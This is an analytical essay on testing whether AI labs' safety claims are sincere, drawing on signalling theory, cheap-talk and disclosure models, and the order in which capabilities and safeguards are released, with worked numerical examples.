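# Using the order of AI releases to test whether labs' safety claims are sincere

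## What would it take to show that a safety claim is sincere?

Leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often say that safety concerns determine what they release, when and to whom. Outsiders have trouble checking this. One company may hold a model back because it fears how people would use it, and another because it lacks the computers to serve it, yet both can publish the same announcement. Governments, customers, investors and rival developers still act on such announcements. The order in which products are released is one piece of evidence that anyone can look up, and it shows whether a dangerous ability came out before or after the protection against it.

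A dispute from November 2026 shows the difficulty. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

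The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, took this mainly as a warning. He conceded that some of it might be public relations but thought some of it reflected real fear. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* ("Too powerful to release?"), asked whether it was a warning or marketing, and noted that part of the public hears only AI companies' repeated boasting. The timing gave that audience more reason for doubt, because Anthropic's shares had started trading five days earlier. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

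Both camps accept the same reporting. They differ over what it is evidence for.

### Claims, commitments and sincerity

A safety claim is a company's public statement that safety explains something it has done, or will do, with a model. Some safety claims are about facts, such as that testers spent six weeks trying to misuse the model, and someone with enough access can check these. Others are about reasons ("we waited because of the risk"), and access to the model helps much less in checking those. A commitment is a claim about what the company will do if some condition arises.

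An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." This is not a commitment in the strict sense, because "may" leaves the company free to slow down or not, so no conduct could break it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That describes a change and its possible effect, but it isn't a strict commitment either.

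*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote before the 2024 US election, sets out what outsiders would need to be confident of before they could trust a developer. The first condition is that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or guard its models so poorly that thieves could cause one. The second is that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate. The third is that it has no plan to harm anyone on purpose, and that if this changed, the signs would show early enough for others to act. This last condition is the awkward one for a study of sincerity because it concerns what the company would do later, under pressures it does not yet face.

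Here, a commitment is sincere if the company would keep it even when the losses from doing so outweigh the gains in trust, sales or influence. This definition depends on conduct rather than the chief executive's private feelings, because outsiders cannot observe feelings, which are a poor guide to behaviour anyway. Ben Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If he is right, an executive could truly believe in that commitment and still run the company much as a cynic would.

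This definition makes sincerity hard to observe, because much of what a lab does for safety is also at least slightly profitable. While it is, an outsider can't learn from it what the lab would do if the profit disappeared. Sincerity also comes in degrees. A company might keep a promise that costs it ten million dollars but drop the same promise if it cost ten billion. "Sincere" is therefore shorthand for "sincere up to some price", and people are usually arguing about the price.

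### Other reasons to talk about safety

Marketing is the motive that critics name most often. The logic, according to Serazio (2026) in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, is that customers will assume a technology able to end civilisation can also deal with their email. Fundraising is a related motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats extinction warnings as a way for insiders to present their own work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Both pieces came out before the Axios report, in October and September, so they make a general case and do not address what those employees said. The timing of the labs' own actions gives that case some support. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, launched new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within a fortnight, as Stan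 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

A reputation for safety also attracts staff. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Nolan reports that most of its early hires came from the AI safety community. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He resigned in September with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

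A company that persuades lawmakers that AI is dangerous, and that it understands the danger better than most, also has a good chance of helping to write the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would have overridden a great deal of state law. Replacing many state rules with one national rule is worth money to a lab whatever the lab believes about risk.

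Liability works differently because the law requires any company that sells shares in the United States to tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic's risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit in California that calls it a "public nuisance", as Farrell (2026) notes in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*.

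The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings, which carried little risk for the company, because managers answer in court for what a prospectus contains. That seems only half right, because the law punishes a company far more readily for leaving a risk out than for putting one in, so even a wholly cynical lab's lawyers would have included the extinction paragraph. The filing's treatment of the cost of safety is more telling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Four weeks later, the company's spokesperson told Axios that it might hold back even at a cost. The two messages may differ because investors and reporters like to hear different things.

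The last rival motive is the need to save computing power. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that concern for safety drove the proposal, but adds that a slowdown would relieve several business problems that rapid progress has created for the labs. He thinks AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use so much computing power that the world needs all the capacity now under construction. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. A lab short of computing power can postpone an expensive model to keep its chips for paying customers, and describe the delay as caution.

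These motives can coexist with each other and with real concern. Coxon insisted in his resignation post that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be true and still sell the product. A single delay can lower a risk, please a regulator and free up chips, and nobody inside the company has to decide which of these was the reason.

In Anthropic's case the overlap is deliberate. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Safety is supposed to be profitable under that plan, so pointing out that it is profitable doesn't show that anyone is insincere. But the better the plan works, the less an outsider can learn about Anthropic's sincerity from watching it behave safely.

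### Whose sincerity, and does it help?

Talking about "the company" as if it had one view is a simplification. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and the insiders in Mills's report disagreed about whether training should continue at all. Their fears, if real, are only weak evidence of what management would give up, as the employees who expected executives to choose profit were pointing out. So a reader can believe every employee Mills spoke to and still doubt both companies. These fears are also hard to explain as marketing, since staff would be promoting their employer by complaining about its executives.

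Sincerity also differs from effectiveness. A lab may sincerely try to make its models safe and still fail because, as Mills reports, researchers have not yet found a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. A lab that cares only about its insurance premiums may hire an excellent security team and protect everyone. Mowshowitz similarly says of Anthropic that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs. He thinks its approach looks good if the problem mainly requires care and operational excellence, but grim if the problem is harder than that.

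Sincerity matters mostly because it predicts what a company will do when safety requires greater sacrifices or nobody is looking, and at present a good deal depends on that. Marcus complains that the United States has no independent panel to review AI models as regulators review drugs, which leaves release decisions to chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest. Brundage adds that developers cut corners when they suspect their rivals are doing so, and that a developer that can show its precautions are real gives its rivals room to take precautions as well.

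### How much a delay proves

Evidence of sincerity works by comparison. Imagine a lab whose new model has shown a dangerous ability in testing, and an observer who starts at even odds, with a probability of 0.5 that the lab is sincere. Suppose that a sincere lab would delay the release with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4. (All the numbers here are invented.) The lab delays. The observer divides the first figure by the second, which gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplies the starting odds by it:

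odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1 × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2

Odds of two to one that the lab is sincere correspond to a probability of about 0.67. The observer has learned something from the delay, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the lab is insincere.

If a computing shortage would make an insincere lab delay with probability 0.75 anyway, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.75, or about 1.07. The probability of sincerity then rises only to 0.52, so the observer learns almost nothing from the same delay.

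A shortage of computing power would delay sincere labs too. Suppose it affects both kinds of lab equally often and independently of any safety concerns. If it raises an insincere lab's chance of delay from 0.4 to 0.75, it raises a sincere lab's from 0.8 to about 0.92. A delay then raises the observer's probability that the lab is sincere from 0.5 to only 0.55. A release on schedule lowers that probability to 0.25 with or without the shortage, because a sincere lab is one third as likely as an insincere one to release on schedule in both cases (0.2 / 0.6 without the shortage, 0.083 / 0.25 with it). A shortage can therefore make a delay weak evidence of sincerity without weakening the evidence against a lab that releases on schedule.

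The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 and accepts the original figures ends up at 0.33 after the delay. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of every piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions, which may explain some of the November argument. The ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so a delay, a blog post about the delay and an interview about the blog post count as roughly one piece.

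Nobody knows the real figures for any lab, but the arithmetic is useful for drawing attention to the second number, which is how often a company with no such commitment would have done the same. The one concrete act that Anthropic's spokesperson gave Axios was a delay to the pre-training of a recent model (the long first stage of building it) to allow for more security. An outsider would want to know whether the chips were ready at the time and what the security was for. A company guards its models against thieves for its own sake, so a cynical lab might well have waited too.

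### What to look at

Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish a sincere safety claim from an insincere one. The first is an action that requires a sacrifice a company without the commitment would not have made. The second is release order, which compares the date of a capability with the date of its counterpart, meaning the safeguard, defensive tool, safety document or public benefit that answers it. The third is a track record, which compares a company's past promises, including those it later rewrote, with what it did about each of them.

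Release dates can be ambiguous because "released" can mean several things. In a staged release, a company makes a model available to successively larger groups, or in successively stronger versions. The early stages often consist of trusted access, in which only vetted organisations may use the model. General availability is the point at which any ordinary customer can use it. For example, a model might go to forty vetted organisations in April and to everyone in August, with a tool for detecting its misuse released in July. The tool would be three months late counting from April but a month early counting from August, and the company would probably count from August because that makes its safety work look better.

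A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and restricting those it judges too dangerous. A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. An outsider can compare the card with the framework to see whether the company did what it had promised, though the same company wrote both.

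## When does a costly act or a warning reveal what a lab values?

A delayed release is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere lab would have released on time. Economists have studied such problems for over fifty years. They compare what sincere and insincere companies would gain and lose from an act to work out which would choose it. The act separates the two kinds if only sincere companies find it worthwhile. If both kinds choose it, or both avoid it, they pool, and an observer learns nothing about sincerity from the choice.

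### Why expense alone proves nothing

In the standard model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer tries to identify productive applicants before hiring them. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Applicants can buy any amount of education, y, which doesn't affect their productivity. It costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is worth 2, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

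Stopping short of y* earns nothing and going beyond it earns nothing extra, so each applicant chooses between no education and exactly y*. The less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones enrol if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y* < 2

If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker gets 0.5 by enrolling and 1 by not enrolling. A more productive worker gets 1.25 by enrolling, so only the more productive workers enrol. Every hire then confirms the employer's belief, and the employer has no reason to change it. If y* is below 1, everybody enrols, and if it is above 2, nobody does. In both cases the employer can't tell the groups apart.

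Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer wants. If education cost the same for people with and without that quality, both groups would make the same choice, however high the cost. He adds that a signal may work for some kinds of job and not others, because its cost can be related to one ability but not another. Postponing a launch has this problem, because it costs least for labs that are short of chips, whatever their values.

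*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes a similar point about states that want to convince each other they mean no harm. A credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but in principle an honest sender could lose nothing by sending it. In practice, Yoder argues, honest senders usually lose something too, because signals of good intentions leave them more exposed. Honest states therefore hesitate to send them, which makes it easier for dishonest states to blend in. A sincere lab that would lose its position by pausing has the same reason to hesitate, so outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a lab that doesn't care about safety.

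AI releases differ from Spence's job market in two ways. First, his applicants enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect, while a few leading labs release models repeatedly. An insincere lab may therefore accept a loss this year so that people believe it next year. Second, Spence's employer learns how productive each worker is some time after hiring and corrects any mistaken belief. Outsiders may never learn why a lab delayed a release, so their mistaken beliefs could last for years.

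### The price of a delay

Suppose that a delay costs any lab 100 in lost business and earns it trust worth 80. A sincere lab values the harm averted by the delay at 40, and an insincere one values it at 5. (These figures are invented.) Delaying leaves the sincere lab better off by 80 + 40 − 100 = 20 and would leave the insincere lab worse off by 15. Only the sincere lab delays. Small changes to the figures undo this result:

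| Cost of delay | Value of trust earned | Sincere lab's gain from delaying | Insincere lab's gain from delaying | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | +20 | −15 | Only the sincere lab |
| 100 | 110 | +50 | +15 | Both |
| 60 | 80 | +60 | +25 | Both |
| 100 | 50 | −10 | −45 | Neither |

The two labs behave differently only when the net cost of delay (its cost minus the value of the trust) is between 5 and 40. Both labs delay when it is below 5, and even the sincere lab releases on schedule when it is above 40. A release on schedule is therefore limited evidence of what a lab values. As the bottom row shows, a lab that cares eight times as much about safety as its rival may still make the same choice.

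Critics who call safety a sales pitch are in effect describing the second row, where a lab gains more from trust than it loses by delaying. The table treats the value of trust as fixed, but that value should fall once observers notice that insincere labs delay too. Suppose trust is worth 110 to a lab that observers are certain is sincere, and proportionally less as they become less certain. Suppose also that half of all labs are sincere. If every lab delayed, observers would learn nothing from a delay, and trust would be worth 55, too little to make delay worthwhile for either kind of lab. In one stable outcome, all the sincere labs delay, and so do about 16% of the insincere ones. Observers then think a delaying lab is 86% likely to be sincere, so trust is worth 95, and an insincere lab does equally well by delaying or releasing. Scepticism is therefore useful, because observers who reward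 every delay in full give insincere labs a reason to delay.

### What free talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI companies' explicit ethical commitments cannot signal good intentions by themselves, because a signal has to reliably accompany the behaviour it stands for. One of her tests is how hard it would be to send the signal without the behaviour, and it is very easy to publish principles without following them.

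A statement can carry some information even when making it requires no sacrifice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who has private information and a receiver who responds to the sender's report with an action that affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be narrower, and the report more useful, when the two sides have more similar interests.

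For example, suppose a lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, while the lab wants them 10 points lighter. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the lab would understate the danger. But the lab can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A lab whose model is at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either option. Labs with less dangerous models therefore prefer 35 and labs with more dangerous ones prefer 85, so both do best by telling the truth.

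If the lab wanted restrictions only 5 points lighter, it could credibly use three ranges, with divisions at about 53 and 87. If the gap were 25 points or more, the regulator would learn nothing from what the lab said. The same reasoning applies to a lab that profits from alarm and wants people to overreact, except that it would skew its report upwards.

A lab's unsupported word may reveal something about how dangerous its model is, because labs with different facts want different responses. A lab with a harmless model would not want the restrictions that suit a dangerous one. But every lab wants outsiders to believe it is sincere, so its word reveals almost nothing about whether it would sacrifice profit to deal with the danger. A claim of sincerity is closer to a job applicant's assurance that he is a good worker, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts with Crawford and Sobel's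 model.

### Four ways to pay

Companies can back up their words with several kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts them by when the sender pays and by whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek had threats between states in mind. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the same four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The examples below come from the brief:

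| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only after breaking the promise | The sender never pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | None; the money is gone | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, over time | None; the payments continue | Continuing verification of AI systems |
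| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Tied hands come closest to meeting Spence's condition by design, since a company is penalized only if it breaks its word. The difficulty is finding someone to impose the penalty. A public promise to test every model is cheap talk unless customers, staff or a court would punish the company for skipping a test, and the wording is firm enough for them to notice when it does.

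Sunk costs are easier to verify but harder to interpret. A testing facility costs the same whether or not anybody acts on the results, and a rich cynical company can afford one as easily as a rich sincere company. Building one distinguishes the two companies only if the sincere one values the results more. The facility may also help improve products, in which case not all of its cost is sunk.

Instalments are a weaker commitment if the company can stop paying them. Quek distinguishes payments the sender cannot escape from payments it might drop, and notes that payments of the second kind may need the support of a tied-hands arrangement. A lab that hires outside inspectors on a contract it can cancel next month has committed to about a month of inspection. A heavy cancellation fee would strengthen the commitment.

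Reducible costs are the least intuitive. One of Quek's examples is the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The evacuation did little to help the United States win a war, but it reduced what the country stood to lose by fighting one, which made its threat to fight more believable. A lab does something similar if it pays for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. The resulting tools make it cheaper to keep a promise to inspect each model. But the same tools may also help engineers fix commercial products. A lab that recovers its money this way does so whether or not it keeps the promise, so the spending no longer shows whether it intends to keep it.

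Quek tested how 1,707 American adults respond to each kind of cost. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more credible at 10, but only reducible costs did at 2. A lab with a small safety budget may therefore still be able to send a convincing signal, but the experiment measured what people found convincing, and people can be wrong. They can also fail to use an informative signal. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers who saw them do so were no more likely to back down.

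The CSET brief defines costly signals as acts or statements that would hurt the sender if it backed down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, since the sender bears those whether or not it backs down. It also leaves open whether backing down would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. The brief describes Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its first Claude model as a costly signal of restraint. Whether that decision distinguished Anthropic from a more cynical lab depends on what such a lab would have lost by doing the same.

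A signal that distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones today may not predict what they will do later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use Quek's four kinds of cost to examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. Power may shift, so that a penalty large enough to deter a government today becomes trivial compared with what it could gain by breaking its word after a breakthrough. The government's intentions may also shift, as leaders leave or change their minds. Companies face the same obstacles, since the profit from breaking a promise can grow and a new chief executive may not share the old one's commitment.

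### What silence tells an observer

Companies also choose what to disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but not lie about it. These models fit a lab that can decide whether to publish a test result but would get into serious trouble for inventing one.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to show why hiding information may not help a seller. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number and may not lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.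 Economists call this process unravelling. Sellers with the best boxes disclose first, then those with the next best have to disclose to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Under Grossman's assumptions, if a lab runs five safety tests and publishes three, outsiders should assume that the other two went as badly as they could have. He assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check it for free afterwards, that they know the seller has the information, and that they reason in the way he describes. The first three conditions often don't hold for labs.

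In a 1983 analysis by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, companies that face a cost of disclosure disclose only news good enough to justify it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the result as a threshold that rises with the cost. Suppose that models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a lab gains one unit of value for each point observers credit it with, and that publishing a score costs 10 units. Labs with scores above 20 publish and the rest stay silent. Observers credit a silent lab with 10 on average, so a lab with a score of 20 breaks even by publishing. If publishing costs 20 units, the threshold is 40. Silence is still bad news, but it may come from a lab with a fairly ordinary score that didn't think publishing was worth the cost.

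Other silent companies may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explores why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one explanation, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. With the same safety scores as before, if publishing is free and only half the labs have run the test, labs that score above about 41 publish. Those with lower scores stay silent, but about 71% of the silent labs have not run the test, so an observer who assumed that a silent lab was hiding a low score would usually be wrong.

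If outsiders excuse labs for not having run a test, a lab that expects a bad result has a reason not to run it. A lab's silence about the results is much more informative when outsiders know that the test took place, for example because the lab has promised to run it on every model.

Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings. Evidence that a model is dangerous can easily fit this definition, since competitors may also learn from it how good the model is.

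### Warnings that rivals also hear

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI system. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer from the warning that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research to catch up. The paper's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Claude Mythos Preview.

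The model needs six quantities. The values here are invented, and the last four share the same units:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability of facing an advanced lab at which the rival starts to find acceleration worthwhile, given the confirmed danger | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced lab if the rival accelerates | 4 |
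| K_L | Loss to a less advanced lab if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| b | What the lab gains from warning, through better defence and any outside reward | 3 |
| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning; each lab's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | 10 |

Each lab issues a warning if the gain, b, exceeds its direct loss from reporting plus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction. An advanced lab loses more because its lead is more valuable.

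The rival can't settle on always accelerating or never accelerating. If it never accelerated, both kinds of lab would report 30% of their dangerous findings. A warning would then come from an advanced lab with probability 0.6, which is above the 0.4 threshold, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced labs would never warn, because they would expect to lose 4 in order to gain 3. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The rival therefore accelerates some of the time, just often enough that a warning comes from an advanced lab with probability exactly 0.4.

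To find how often that is, Ding first calculates b†, the gain from warning at which the rival would accelerate every time:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 5.6

The probability of acceleration after a warning is b divided by b†, or 3 / 5.6, which is about 54%. The share of dangerous findings that each kind of lab reports follows from this:

advanced labs: (3 − 4 × 0.536) / 10 = 8.6%

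less advanced labs: (3 − 2 × 0.536) / 10 = 19.3%

Less advanced labs therefore warn more than twice as often, even though they have the same evidence and gain the same amount from warning. A lab whose reporting cost is 1.5 will publish if it is behind and keep quiet if it is ahead.

A lab that stays silent about a danger therefore need not be acting in bad faith. Advanced labs in this example withhold 91% of their dangerous findings, but not because they care less about accidents. Suppose some advanced labs were insincere, cared nothing for safety and never warned anyone, while the rival behaved as before. If an observer thought an advanced lab was equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and somehow learned that it had withheld a dangerous finding, the observer should lower the probability that it was sincere only from 0.5 to about 0.48.

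Public silence is even harder to interpret when labs can also warn privately. Ding considers a lab that can report to defenders in confidence, though this reaches fewer of them. Some advanced labs switch to the private channel, while less advanced ones continue to warn in public. In Ding's numerical example, the chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate drops from 61% to 8%, and both kinds of lab report more of their findings overall. An outsider who counted only public warnings would miss the private reports and might think worse of the labs that made them.

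Ding also concludes that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, even though some lead the rival to speed up. This holds when the lab's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab pays to prepare the warning and may lose business to the rival. It would accept those costs only if it expected better defence to reduce the danger by more than the rival's haste increased it.

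This guarantee no longer holds when the lab gets an outside reward for warning, such as publicity, a subsidy or gentler treatment from a regulator. In Ding's example, warnings with no outside reward cut the probability of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A reward of 1.725 units increases the cut to 0.039 points, because labs that would have stayed silent now warn too. Beyond a reward of 4.2, the extra acceleration outweighs the extra defence and warnings raise the risk. The best reward is zero if the lab already stands to lose enough from an accident.

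Critics accuse labs of issuing warnings for the publicity. If publicity rewards labs as much as these critics claim, an outsider can't infer from a lab's willingness to warn that the warning made anyone safer. The reward is also difficult to detect from the warnings themselves. Ding finds that as the reward grows, labs publish more warnings and rivals react to more of them, but the proportion of warnings that come from advanced labs stays the same until rivals accelerate after every warning.

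These results depend on several assumptions. Ding assumes that the evidence is verifiable, so the rival never doubts the danger, and that the warning contains no direct information about the model's performance. A real announcement may include benchmark scores, as Anthropic's did in April, which leaves rivals less to infer. The rival must also believe it can still catch up, since an unbeatable lead would discourage it from trying. There is some evidence that labs react to news of each other's progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that was a rumour about mathematics, and a rival might treat a confirmed danger with more caution.

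### Warnings that rivals doubt

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), drops the assumption that rivals believe the evidence. In its model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab in a race has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened rival might slow down. The rival discounts the other lab's warnings because it knows about this incentive.

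Labs may set the risk threshold for acting so high that they never reach it, because acting could make them fall behind in the race. Once labs are in this situation, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Labs can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only their most alarming results to make a warning seem more severe. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself.

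A sincere warning can be hard to recognise because a lab well ahead of everyone else may be the first to see a real danger, and its rivals will be the least able to check. They may reasonably treat an honest warning as a tactic, so the warning's failure to slow anyone down is little evidence of whether the lab meant it.

Ding's model adds a further difficulty, because a rival that can nearly reproduce the evidence is probably also close enough to catch up. The competitors most likely to believe a warning may therefore also have the most to gain from speeding up after it. A lab that wanted to protect people without setting off a race would have good reason to show its evidence to defenders or an independent evaluator before telling the public. But a lab with something to hide would also prefer to keep the matter private, so outsiders could begin to tell the two apart only later, by finding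 out who received the evidence and when.

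## How can the order of releases be measured and read?

Release dates have an advantage over warnings as evidence because a lab can describe its motives however it likes but can't easily change the day a product became available.

Even so, nobody seems to have published a validated test that infers a lab's sincerity from the order of its releases. The closest work covers related questions. The CSET brief interprets individual release decisions as costly signals. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether companies kept their promises to the US government. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how many days outside testers had with each model before its release. To validate a test of release order, researchers would have to score companies with it and compare the scores with more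 direct evidence of the companies' priorities, such as internal records that emerge in court. The procedure described here combines parts that other fields have used for years, but its error rate is unknown.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that society probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but may be able to influence how quickly and in what order technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent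 powers had offensive versions, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for research funders, regulators and companies. Its protective technologies include safety technologies, which make the dangerous technology itself less risky, defensive technologies, which reduce the risk without changing that technology, and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. For an image generator, these might be a filter that blocks certain requests, a detector that recognises the generator's pictures, and a more limited generator that can't depict real people. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), concludes that both are sometimes possible.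 A lab is better placed than most to do both for its own products, because it tests the model and chooses the launch date.

The order of releases alone does not establish motive. A cynical company may ship protection first because customers demand it, and a sincere one may have good reasons to ship it later. The principle can also favour developing a technology sooner. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because that order could shorten the time the world spent without adequate defences.

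### Choosing pairs

The first step is to list pairs, each consisting of a capability and its counterpart. The person compiling the list should finish it before looking up any dates. If a lab shipped ten of 20 counterparts on time, someone who picked five pairs after seeing the dates could report that the lab is always late or that it never is, depending on which result they wanted.

Anyone who follows AI will already know some of the dates, so choosing pairs by a fixed rule is safer than choosing them by judgement. One possible rule includes every dangerous capability named in the company's own safety framework, for every flagship model it released over three years. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers that have published such frameworks. A typical framework sets capability thresholds at which a model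 would need new safeguards, which makes it a promise about order. A company has little reason to object to being judged by pairs it named itself. It may have left out some that would reflect badly on it, though, so the list should also include capabilities named in rivals' frameworks.

### Fixing the dates

The observer then has to decide which stage of a release counts as "available". Google said in 2025 that it would publish a detailed technical report once its Gemini 2.5 models were generally available. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Google considered the version already released a "Preview". If the lag is measured from general availability, a report published that day has no lag, however long people have been using the preview.

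Sometimes even the preview is too late a starting point. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before launch suits products such as cars, where the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can be dangerous while still inside the lab. A sensible rule is to start the clock at the earliest stage at which the harm could occur. For fake images made by customers, that is the first day any customer could use the generator, and for a model that misbehaves while working for the lab's own staff, it is the first day of internal use.

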